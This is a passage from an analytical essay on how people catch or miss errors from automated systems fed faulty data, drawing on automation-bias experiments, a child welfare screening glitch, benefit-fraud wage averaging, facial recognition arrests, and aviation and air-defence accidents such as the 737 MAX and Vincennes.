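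Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it did not indicate accuracy in the experiment, because tested and untested advisers were wrong equally often. Faulty inputs can create the same problem outside the laboratory. An army might test its targeting software thoroughly on good data, and an officer who trusts it for that reason would still approve a strike on the clinic when the data is faulty.

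The analysis leaves out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden. That makes sense for measuring bias, because a participant who can't check the advice isn't neglecting to check it. But those rounds most resemble a failed sensor, where the person has lost part of the evidence and the machine may have too. The experiment also gives no rate for omission errors, since participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

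### Reliability, effort and attitude

People tend to rely more on a system that has usually been right. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that participants made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Even so, people usually miss fewer errors in total with a more accurate system, because it makes fewer. For example, if a system is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases and people catch 40% of its errors, they miss 60. If a better system is wrong in 2% of those cases and people catch only 20% of its errors, they miss 16.

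Relying on the better system becomes dangerous when its inputs deteriorate and people don't check it more. If it starts to be wrong in 10% of cases, perhaps because a war has made half its database out of date, people who still catch only 20% of its errors will miss 80 errors in every 1,000 cases. They would have been safer with the worse system, because its errors had got them into the habit of checking.

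The largest of these experiments found that the accuracy of early suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people handled later ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, with a suggested figure above each one. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half.

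Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table separately. Three examples may also be too few to build or destroy trust, especially over a few minutes. Skitka's students saw 100 events, and Dratsch's radiologists started with ten correct suggestions. But all the radiologists started this way, so we can't tell from their results how much it contributed.

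The effort needed to make a correction had a clearer effect. Some of Beck's workers only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to enter the right figure. Those who had to enter a figure corrected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also changed fewer figures that were already right, so c and w both fell. In a simple comparison, their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and a regression that controlled for other factors found no difference. A welfare office that makes staff justify every override in writing might likewise get fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken.

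Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. About 1,200 of the workers had completed a survey on the subject a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI corrected more suggestions, both wrong and right, and were more accurate overall. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, a q of 57%. Readiness to reject suggestions improves accuracy at that rate but might not at 2%, so sceptics won't necessarily be better reviewers elsewhere.

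Workers were also much better at catching some errors than others. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures, about 77% of real figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, and only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules for what counted as valid. The workers and screens were the same in each case, so a single rate for "following wrong advice" can hide large differences between types of error. A reviewer may reliably spot impossible numbers but hardly ever notice a plausible number with the wrong meaning.

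### Workload, time and expertise

Heavy workloads encourage reliance, but people also follow wrong advice when they have nothing else to do. Skitka's students had a tracking task that needed constant attention, while Beck's workers had only one task. The workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables and still missed many errors. They took no longer over wrong suggestions than over right ones, which suggests that the errors often didn't make them pause. Checking can be hard work even without competing tasks, particularly when the person only half understands the rule they have to apply.

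Earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite disagree about whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure. In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found 19 negative consultations in 280 estimates with a ten-second countdown and the same number in 280 without one. In those cases, the average distance from the true percentage was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the estimates, the experts also moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure. Time pressure may therefore have made errors larger without making them more common, although 38 cases are too few to be sure. A countdown also only roughly imitates pressure at work, which, as they point out, usually comes from a large number of cases.

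Experts generally rely less on wrong advice than novices do, though how much less varies widely. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did better than the beginners, and Rosbach's more experienced pathologists moved their judgements less towards the AI's. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers research on AI systems that explain their outputs, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all gave experts tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs, tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in.

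The survey infers that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to check the machine's advice. Beck's results give this only limited support. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the task was too hard for extra motivation to help. But the bonus was only 75 pence, a very different incentive from a radiologist's sense of responsibility for a patient. The mammogram results are harder to reconcile with the survey, because the readers were experts doing a familiar task.

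Kahn and colleagues report that Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. If that pattern held, the cadets' better grasp of AI should have helped them. But in the later experiment, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The result on attitudes also conflicts with Beck's finding that they mattered most. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, including the time allowed for each answer and the much smaller number of wrong-advice trials in the aircraft task.

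### When people reject right advice

Beck and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. People seem to forgive another person's error more readily than a machine's.

This aversion seems to be the opposite of automation bias, yet Skitka's students kept following an aid they knew to be unreliable. A likely reason for the difference is the order of events. Her students saw the instruction while they were deciding what to do, and following it saved them the effort of deciding. Dratsch's radiologists also had the suggestion when they read the mammogram. Kahn's participants committed to an answer first and were reminded of it on screen when the advice arrived, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. The people in Berger's analysis, who took too little of the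 AI's good advice, had also answered first. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks and the people differed too.

People may also reject correct advice because they misunderstand the case. In one table shown to Beck's workers, from the technology company BlackBerry, the suggested figure was right, but recognising this took some knowledge of how companies account for the electricity they buy. Only 21% handled the table correctly. General distrust of AI is unlikely to be the reason, because the same workers accepted many wrong suggestions in other tables. The remedy for this kind of mistake is to teach people how emissions accounting works. Telling them to trust the software more could lead them to miss more errors in the other tables.

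### Wrong advice beside sound evidence

In nearly all these experiments, researchers planted a wrong recommendation and left the evidence beside it intact. Skitka's gauges were always right, the emissions tables contained the right figures, and the mammograms were genuine images of the patients. Rosbach used a working AI model that made its own mistakes, mostly because the images differed from its training images. The experts saw the same images and could count the cells themselves. Under the definitions set out at the start, these are model errors, real or simulated, and the person always has sound evidence to check them against.

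An input fault often removes that advantage, as when the software and the officer both rely on the old "depot" entry. The experiments measure how often people fail to use good evidence, which is a problem of attention, effort and judgment, so they can't show how often people would notice that the evidence was bad.

It is therefore hard to say how far catch rates fall when the fault is in the data. The closest these experiments come to a stale record is a real emissions figure taken from the wrong year. Workers caught most of those, but they had been told to look for the right year's column, which was a few centimetres away on the same screen.

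## What happens when agencies act on wrong scores, records and matches?

Staff catch a fair number of the errors caused by faulty data if they have information about the case that the fault doesn't affect. Without it, adding a person to the decision seems to help much less, even if that person is free to disagree. The evidence comes from a software glitch at a child welfare hotline, two benefit systems that averaged people's earnings, and a small number of wrongful arrests. It is messier than laboratory evidence because none of these was a planned experiment.

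### The hotline glitch

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which showed a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimated how likely the authorities were to remove a child from the home later, and a second estimated how likely somebody was to report the child again. The tool displayed the highest score from either model for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

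The models used records of earlier contact with child welfare, the courts, public benefits and mental health services. Because of the glitch, some live database queries returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The models handled the zeros correctly, but the input was faulty because missing data appeared as a real value.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the inputs afterwards and compared the corrected scores with the scores staff had seen. Records change as a case develops, and a later record may name a different adult as the perpetrator, so some corrected scores reflect facts that nobody had when the call came in. The researchers expected this weakness to matter much less than the false zeros.

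Staff did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Staff seem to have picked out many of the families whose risk the tool had understated.

The results for overstated risk were weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

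In a longer 2022 version of the paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed a slightly different sample of 10,946 cases. The displayed score was exactly right in only 22% of them, though most of the errors were small. Many of the flags were missing.

| | Tool showed a flag | Tool showed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs would have produced a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
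| Correct inputs would not have produced a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the cases that should have had a flag appeared without one. Staff investigated about 77% of the cases in the top row, and the rate was much the same whether or not they saw the flag. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 65% of such cases. The tool seems to have made staff more likely to investigate high-risk families even when it failed to flag them. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this happened because most of these cases still had fairly high scores on the screen, and because the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general.

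False flags were so rare that the study supports few conclusions about them. A percentage based on 41 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is more than the gap between 57% and 66% in the earlier version. In the 2022 analysis, staff were more likely to investigate wrongly flagged cases than similar unflagged ones, and investigators were less likely to find that the wrongly flagged families needed services. The difference in investigation rates did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance. Fogliato and colleagues treat the pattern as a hint of automation bias, which the 2020 version had not found. The two versions are compatible, because staff could override false flags a little more often than true ones and still investigate some families only because of a flag.

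### What the hotline staff could see

Call workers had independent evidence from the call itself and from the county's data system, where the family history that had reached the tool as zeros was still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff had time to look, and that many had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff might not do as well.

The tool showed workers only a score, not the inputs behind it. A list of inputs might have exposed the glitch, since a worker could have noticed a zero beside a family they knew well. But it might also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the original records. As it was, workers apparently corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken.

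The workers may also have given the score little weight and judged mainly by the call and the family's history, without thinking of this as correcting anything. That would produce much the same pattern as noticing that a score looked wrong. They can't have ignored the tool altogether, because it did change their decisions overall.

People in other settings have caught different errors. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Bushway and colleagues (2012) on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low. The hotline staff, by contrast, did best with scores that were too low, perhaps because it is easier for a call worker to spot a danger the score has missed than to establish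 that a family is safe.

### What the hotline study leaves unknown

An error rate can't be calculated from this study because the data do not show whether the child was safe when staff closed a case without investigating. By the figures above, staff closed roughly 450 of the 1,958 cases that should have had a flag and didn't, and nobody knows how many of those decisions were mistakes. Even in the investigated cases, the outcome is another official's decision to offer services, which is only a rough guide to whether the child was in danger.

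The tool predicts removals and repeat reports, while the call worker also has to consider what the caller said and how many cases the county can investigate, so a correct score does not always mean a correct decision. Staff rejected 43% of false flags, but that figure is not the correct override rate (c), because some of the families whose flags they rejected may have needed a visit anyway.

The errors were also not random, because Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the details of a case whether its score would be wrong. Among families with the same correct score, staff were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score was too low, and investigators were more likely to find that these families needed help. These families were probably at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated. Staff may therefore have found these errors easier to recognise than random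 ones.

The study gives another reason to keep people involved. Staff investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases, a gap of 9 points. If the tool alone had chosen the same number of cases, taking those with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. This differs from Kentucky, where judges' overrides treated Black defendants more harshly, although a narrower gap does not prove that there were fewer errors.

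### Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia

Michigan wanted less discretion in identifying benefit fraud, so in October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how the system worked. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the weeks in which people had claimed benefits. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the system divided the quarter's pay by 13 and assigned an equal share to each week. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for eight weeks would seem to have earned $500 in each week of benefits.

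MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers that included "I needed the money". Anyone who chose that answer received a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied any intent in the previous question. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post received the same finding. The penalty could reach four times the amount overpaid. The system checked claims up to six years old, so many questionnaires went to people who had stopped claiming, sometimes at addresses they had left.

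Averaging the wages was an input fault, because it turned real figures into false ones for particular weeks. The rule that treated silence as intent was a model error, since it would have been wrong even with perfect wage data.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed its findings. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had started and then referred to an investigator. The widely quoted error rate of 93% (Associated Press, 2017) comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had covered 22,427 cases.

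The two groups are not really comparable, so the difference in their reversal rates doesn't show that investigators roughly halved the share of wrong findings. The court record shows that reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, and federal inspectors had found that most of the computer-decided cases they examined rested on one. The computer's group was therefore bound to have a very high reversal rate. The cases that went to an investigator may have included more people who had replied, or more with evidence against them.

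The two groups are also hard to separate. By the state's count, the computer decided 64% of these cases, but elsewhere the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". Staff who decided a case could use the same logic trees (fixed sets of if-then rules) as the computer. In one case, an employee swore that she had made the decision herself, but according to the file, the system closed the case automatically about four hours after somebody opened it.

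The reversal rates also leave out claimants whom staff cleared, because they had no fraud finding to reverse. The 44% is therefore the share of wrong findings among the accusations staff didn't clear, and it doesn't measure how many wrong accusations they stopped. Suppose that in both groups 850 of every 1,000 initial accusations were wrong, and that staff never cleared a guilty person. To bring the share down to 44%, staff would have had to clear about 730 of the 850, a c of 86%. Staff who applied the same rules as the computer are unlikely to have cleared that many, so much of the difference probably reflects which cases they received.

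The reasons for the reversals are more useful evidence. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which reviewers had reversed 47.5%. The averaged wages were the reason for 72% of these reversals, or about a third of all the staff-involved findings reviewed by then. Staff had accepted an inference that they could not have corrected by checking the same file more carefully, because a quarterly total does not show which weeks somebody worked.

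In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant by phone and learned something that was not in the record.

The case of one claimant who sued shows how little human approval may add. Her former employer said she had resigned, but she said she had been laid off. The agency posted a questionnaire to an address in Flint that she had probably left, and a later notice to the same address came back as undeliverable. She then rang the agency and gave the address of a homeless shelter, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. Two weeks later it found her guilty of fraud. The examiner swore that he had decided the case on the information available at the time, and that his manager had approved it. That may be true, but they were relying on an old address and a missing reply, and the manager's review of the same file added no independent evidence. She eventually won an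 appeal.

A reversal does not always mean that the claimant did nothing wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also reversed findings based on averages unless the employer produced a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of these people may have worked in the weeks they claimed for, but the agency could not prove it.

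Australia's Robodebt scheme spread yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. The records were accurate, but assuming equal fortnightly earnings was reasonable only for people with steady work. Government officers had previously asked employers for payslips when tax records didn't match the income recipients had reported. The scheme dropped this step and told recipients to disprove the discrepancies. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that an average by itself could not establish a debt.

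Agencies can still sensibly use averaged earnings to decide whom to ask. The federal court in Michigan accepted them as a tool for investigating overpayments but not as the only basis for a finding of fraud. Once an agency finds a discrepancy, someone still has to get the payslip.

### Lookalikes and line-ups

Police forces that use facial recognition often have a similar rule. Under Orlando's policy, officers must treat a match only as an investigative lead and make their own identification. Wrongful arrests have happened despite such rules, partly because officers usually confirm a match by asking a witness, and the search has already affected what the witness sees.

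Facial recognition software compares a picture of the suspect, often a poor still from a security camera, with a large collection of stored photographs and returns the closest. If the suspect is not in the collection, or the still is too blurred to identify him, the closest photograph is of a stranger who looks like him. Police then show a witness that photograph in a line-up with pictures of other people, known as fillers. The ACLU of Minnesota explains that the stranger is likely to look more like the suspect than the fillers do, so the witness is more likely to choose him by mistake.

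A witness's identification is weaker evidence when police found the suspect through a face search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest witness picks the real culprit out of six photographs 80% of the time, however police found him, and that police think a suspect is as likely to be guilty as not. The witness might pick an innocent suspect one time in six if police found him in a way that had nothing to do with his face. Being picked then raises the chance that he is guilty from 50% to about 83%. An innocent suspect found by a face search will look like the culprit, so the witness might pick him 60% of the time. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt only to about 57%.

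The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that represents one of the people arrested, says this problem contributed to the arrests of Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit. In Orlando, according to the campaign group Right on Crime, officers found a man named Burgess through a decades-old mugshot and put him in a photo line-up, where a hotel employee identified him. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

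More witnesses do not solve the problem. In July 2025, the trade publication Biometric Update reported on Robert Dillon, whom police in Florida arrested after a false match. The police said the match was not their only reason, since two witnesses had each picked his photograph from a group of similar ones. But Dillon looked like the suspect, so the witnesses could make the same mistake as the software for the same reason. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint would have been a better check because it does not depend on what the suspect looks like.

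Few cases are known. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) summarises a Washington Post report that found police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after false facial recognition matches. ACLU of Georgia lists at least 14 people, including Kimberlee Williams, who lost her job because of her arrest. The ACLU sues over such arrests and has an interest in publicising them, but the true total could easily be higher, since police rarely have to disclose that they used the software.

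Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches are Black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that Dillon, the plaintiff, is white and that the ACLU links the pattern to bias in the software. Most systems in US government tests have shown some racial bias, but the best now show very little.

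These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches returned the wrong person or how often detectives rejected a bad match. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen 91% since 2023 and credits policy changes and a legal settlement in 2024. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but the figure doesn't show whether detectives have become better at recognising them.

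### Evidence that comes with the job

Hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, while detectives could ignore a match whenever they liked, so formal authority does not explain why the hotline staff did better. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* shows that a consultant had proposed a rule for MiDAS much like Allegheny's, under which examiners would review the computer's recommendations and need a manager's approval to depart from them. The rule would not have helped much if the examiners had seen only averaged wages.

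The outcomes in these cases seem to depend most on whether the person had independent evidence, the second of the three things a correct override requires. The hotline staff had a caller's account and the original records. Michigan's examiners often had only a quarterly total and an unanswered form, and the witnesses saw a line-up that the faulty match had shaped.

Detectives could have checked an alibi, though, so it isn't enough for independent evidence to exist. A call worker hears the caller in every case, even without doubting the score, but a detective has to decide to look for an alibi and has little reason to once a witness has confirmed the match.

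Other differences may have contributed, including the hotline staff's training and the Michigan agency's wish to find more fraud. The comparison also favours the hotline because researchers could examine its decisions whether they turned out well or badly, while the arrests are known only because the checks failed.

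## What happens when a sensor gives aircraft or air defences wrong data?

Pilots usually have the independent evidence that Michigan's fraud examiners lacked, because an airliner carries several instruments that measure the same thing. But a flight crew may have only a few minutes to work out which instrument is wrong, and an air defence crew may have one minute or less.

In five well-known cases between 1983 and 2019, people who were given wrong sensor data prevented some disasters and caused others. All the systems followed fixed rules written by engineers, and none used machine learning. Official investigators examined four of the cases. The main source for the fifth, a Soviet missile alarm, is the officer who was on duty.

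### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. These engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

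According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger MCAS if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The pilots could reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. They could also cut the power to the stabiliser motor.

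On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left sensor on a MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the replacement read about 21 degrees higher than the right sensor. A US repair firm had most likely miscalibrated it a year earlier, perhaps by leaving a switch on its test equipment in the wrong position. That mistake would also have caused the firm's final test to miss the error.

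The aircraft left for Jakarta that night as flight 043. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and it kept shaking throughout the 96-minute flight. He compared his display with the first officer's and a standby instrument, worked out that his own was wrong, and handed over the controls. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. After 12 activations of MCAS over about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor. He later switched it back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for good. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed in Jakarta.

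The captain told the engineers there about disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not about the shaking column or the switches, so the next crew didn't have the most useful evidence available. Investigators listed this gap in the maintenance log as a contributing factor, according to the part of their list reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

That crew took off the next morning as flight 610. MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and they extended the flaps again. This disabled MCAS for about two minutes, but they didn't know the software existed, so they had no reason to link the flaps to the nose-down movements. They then retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The captain kept correcting the pitch while the first officer spent more than a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed,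 which covered the false speed readings but not the stabiliser.

About a minute before the crash, which killed all 189 people on board, the captain asked the first officer to take over. From then on, according to KNKT's timeline, the software trimmed the nose down for more than 20 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for about 13. By the end he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, while certification rules allow no more than 75 for a brief two-handed pull.

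In March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to a reading 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew quickly identified the right remedy. After MCAS activated a second time, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but too late to regain control. The stabiliser was already holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls, and they couldn't adjust it by hand. The NTSB infers from the flight data that somebody later switched the stabiliser motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

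Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by the faulty sensor reading. US investigators contested the report, and the NTSB (2022) unusually published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out. How much such reports should blame the crew is a separate question from whether the crew could have saved the aircraft.

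### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing had relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong. KNKT found that Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, which amounts to a correct override rate of 100%. American certification guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing therefore rated a false activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to do the more rigorous study that might have exposed the reliance on a single sensor.

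The simulator tests behind this rating left out most of what the pilots later faced. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without the shaking control column or conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty sensor also produces. The tests never included repeated activations that pilots failed to correct fully. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the direction MCAS moved it, so two uncorrected activations could take it to its limit.

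A faulty input can cause an error and also make it harder to detect. In the laboratory experiments, a person who doubted the machine could check separate, accurate evidence. On the MAX, the reading that triggered the wrong action also set off false warnings that made the evidence harder to use. KNKT suggests that the noise of the shaking column may have covered the sound of the trim wheel, the most direct sign that the stabiliser was moving. An alert that should have told pilots that the two sensors disagreed was missing.

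The pilots also had no description of the software. Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight manual, and the FAA agreed, on the grounds that it worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure worked on flight 043. But a runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, while MCAS stopped and started, and the crew needed 12 activations to recognise that the procedure applied.

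### Air France 447

An automated system that detects unreliable sensor data can stop and hand control to a person. This happened on 1 June 2009, when ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots could have kept its attitude and engine power roughly where they were until the probes cleared, which would have happened within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board.

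The crew had complete discretion and plenty of reliable evidence, since their displays still showed the aircraft's attitude and engine power, and a recorded voice repeatedly announced a stall. Kahn and colleagues, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute the failure to both human error and a system that presented too many alerts at once. The NTSB cites the French investigators' finding that the on-screen messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked probes or find the right procedure.

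The stall warning also stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled, because its software ignored angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was very low. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

Airbus normally designs its aircraft to stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Without reliable speed data, the aircraft lost its protection against stalling, so the crew suddenly had to do what the automation had almost always done for them. Kahn and colleagues report a concern that such protection had made pilots too dependent on it and weakened their skills. That is plausible, but one accident can't establish it, and that warning might also have confused a pilot with fresh skills.

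Boeing usually does the opposite, with systems that warn pilots who approach a limit but let them exceed it. Kahn and colleagues observe that both companies' aircraft are very safe, and that problems tend to arise when a design departs from its own principles or pilots aren't told about a change. Both happened with MCAS, which kept counteracting the inputs of pilots who believed they had final control.

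### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems with much the same range of automation. With either one, the crew can identify every radar track by hand or let the system do it. Either system can recommend a target and wait for approval, or fire by itself unless somebody stops it. The Army and Navy have used these options very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Training consisted largely of drills, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

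Patriot missile batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot batteries misidentified coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people.

One of these aircraft was a British Tornado returning from a mission. Britain's military inquiry found that the battery had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad. The battery had also signalled the Tornado to identify itself as friendly but received no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The case therefore combined missing data with a poor rule for interpreting it. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had only a limited view of aircraft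 in the wider area, and they had about a minute to decide.

Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, so the crews actively approved firing at the wrong target rather than just failing to veto the shot in time. One researcher quoted in the paper concluded that a semi-automatic system is in practice fully automatic if its operators are badly trained.

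The automatic default was also better suited to a barrage of missiles than to the 2003 war in Iraq, where nearly everything in the air was friendly. When real threats are that rare, even a low misclassification rate can make many of the alarms false. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system's protocols, displays and software did not fit the mission.

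The Navy relies more on people. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might well be malfunctioning. But it also told them to assume, when time was short, that a contact was an enemy if it did not reply correctly, so a Tornado with a dead transponder might have been in danger from an Aegis ship too.

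### USS Vincennes

The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft and, according to Kahn and colleagues, identified it as civilian, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

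Investigators found no fault in the Aegis system's data. Errors entered the information between the screen and the captain, who had to decide within minutes based on what his crew told him, and his decision wrongly overrode the system.

It is less clear whether the crew distrusted Aegis. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?*, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says the crew did not seem to recognise the information. People who misread a screen because they expect an attack are not weighing the machine's judgment against their own. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more would have helped little unless someone had also reread the altitude.

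The contrast between Patriot and Aegis shows that organisations can create quite different jobs around similar technology, but not which approach is safer. The two systems faced different threats, and both services have used them successfully for decades. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may reflect lessons from it.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, but the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at the early-warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported a malfunction. He had no power to launch missiles himself, but his superiors would have had only minutes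 to respond to a real attack.

In interviews years later, Petrov gave several grounds for his decision:

- The United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- Soviet ground radars had not picked up any missiles.

The radars were the only separate source of data about what was in the sky, but they couldn't detect missiles below the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection meant little in the first minutes. Petrov's distrust of the satellites was a judgment about how often their alarms would be wrong, and he would have distrusted them just as much in a real attack. The small number of missiles was probably the best evidence of a false alarm, because it didn't fit what he knew about American strategy, but a limited strike on the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same. Petrov said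 he had never been sure that the alarm was false.

He was an engineer who knew the system well, and he credited his civilian education. He said the other officers on the rota were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. He may have been right, but nobody can know what they would have done.

### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

| Case | Fault | What the automation did | Time and evidence | Effect of discretion |
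|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 2018 | Miscalibrated angle sensor | Repeatedly pushed the nose down | Several minutes, sound instruments on the right, a third pilot | Helped: the crew switched off the motor and landed |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | The same sensor | The same | About nine minutes, the same instruments, two pilots | Not enough: 189 died |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Wrong reading from angle sensor | The same | A few minutes, sound instruments on the right | Came too late: 157 died |
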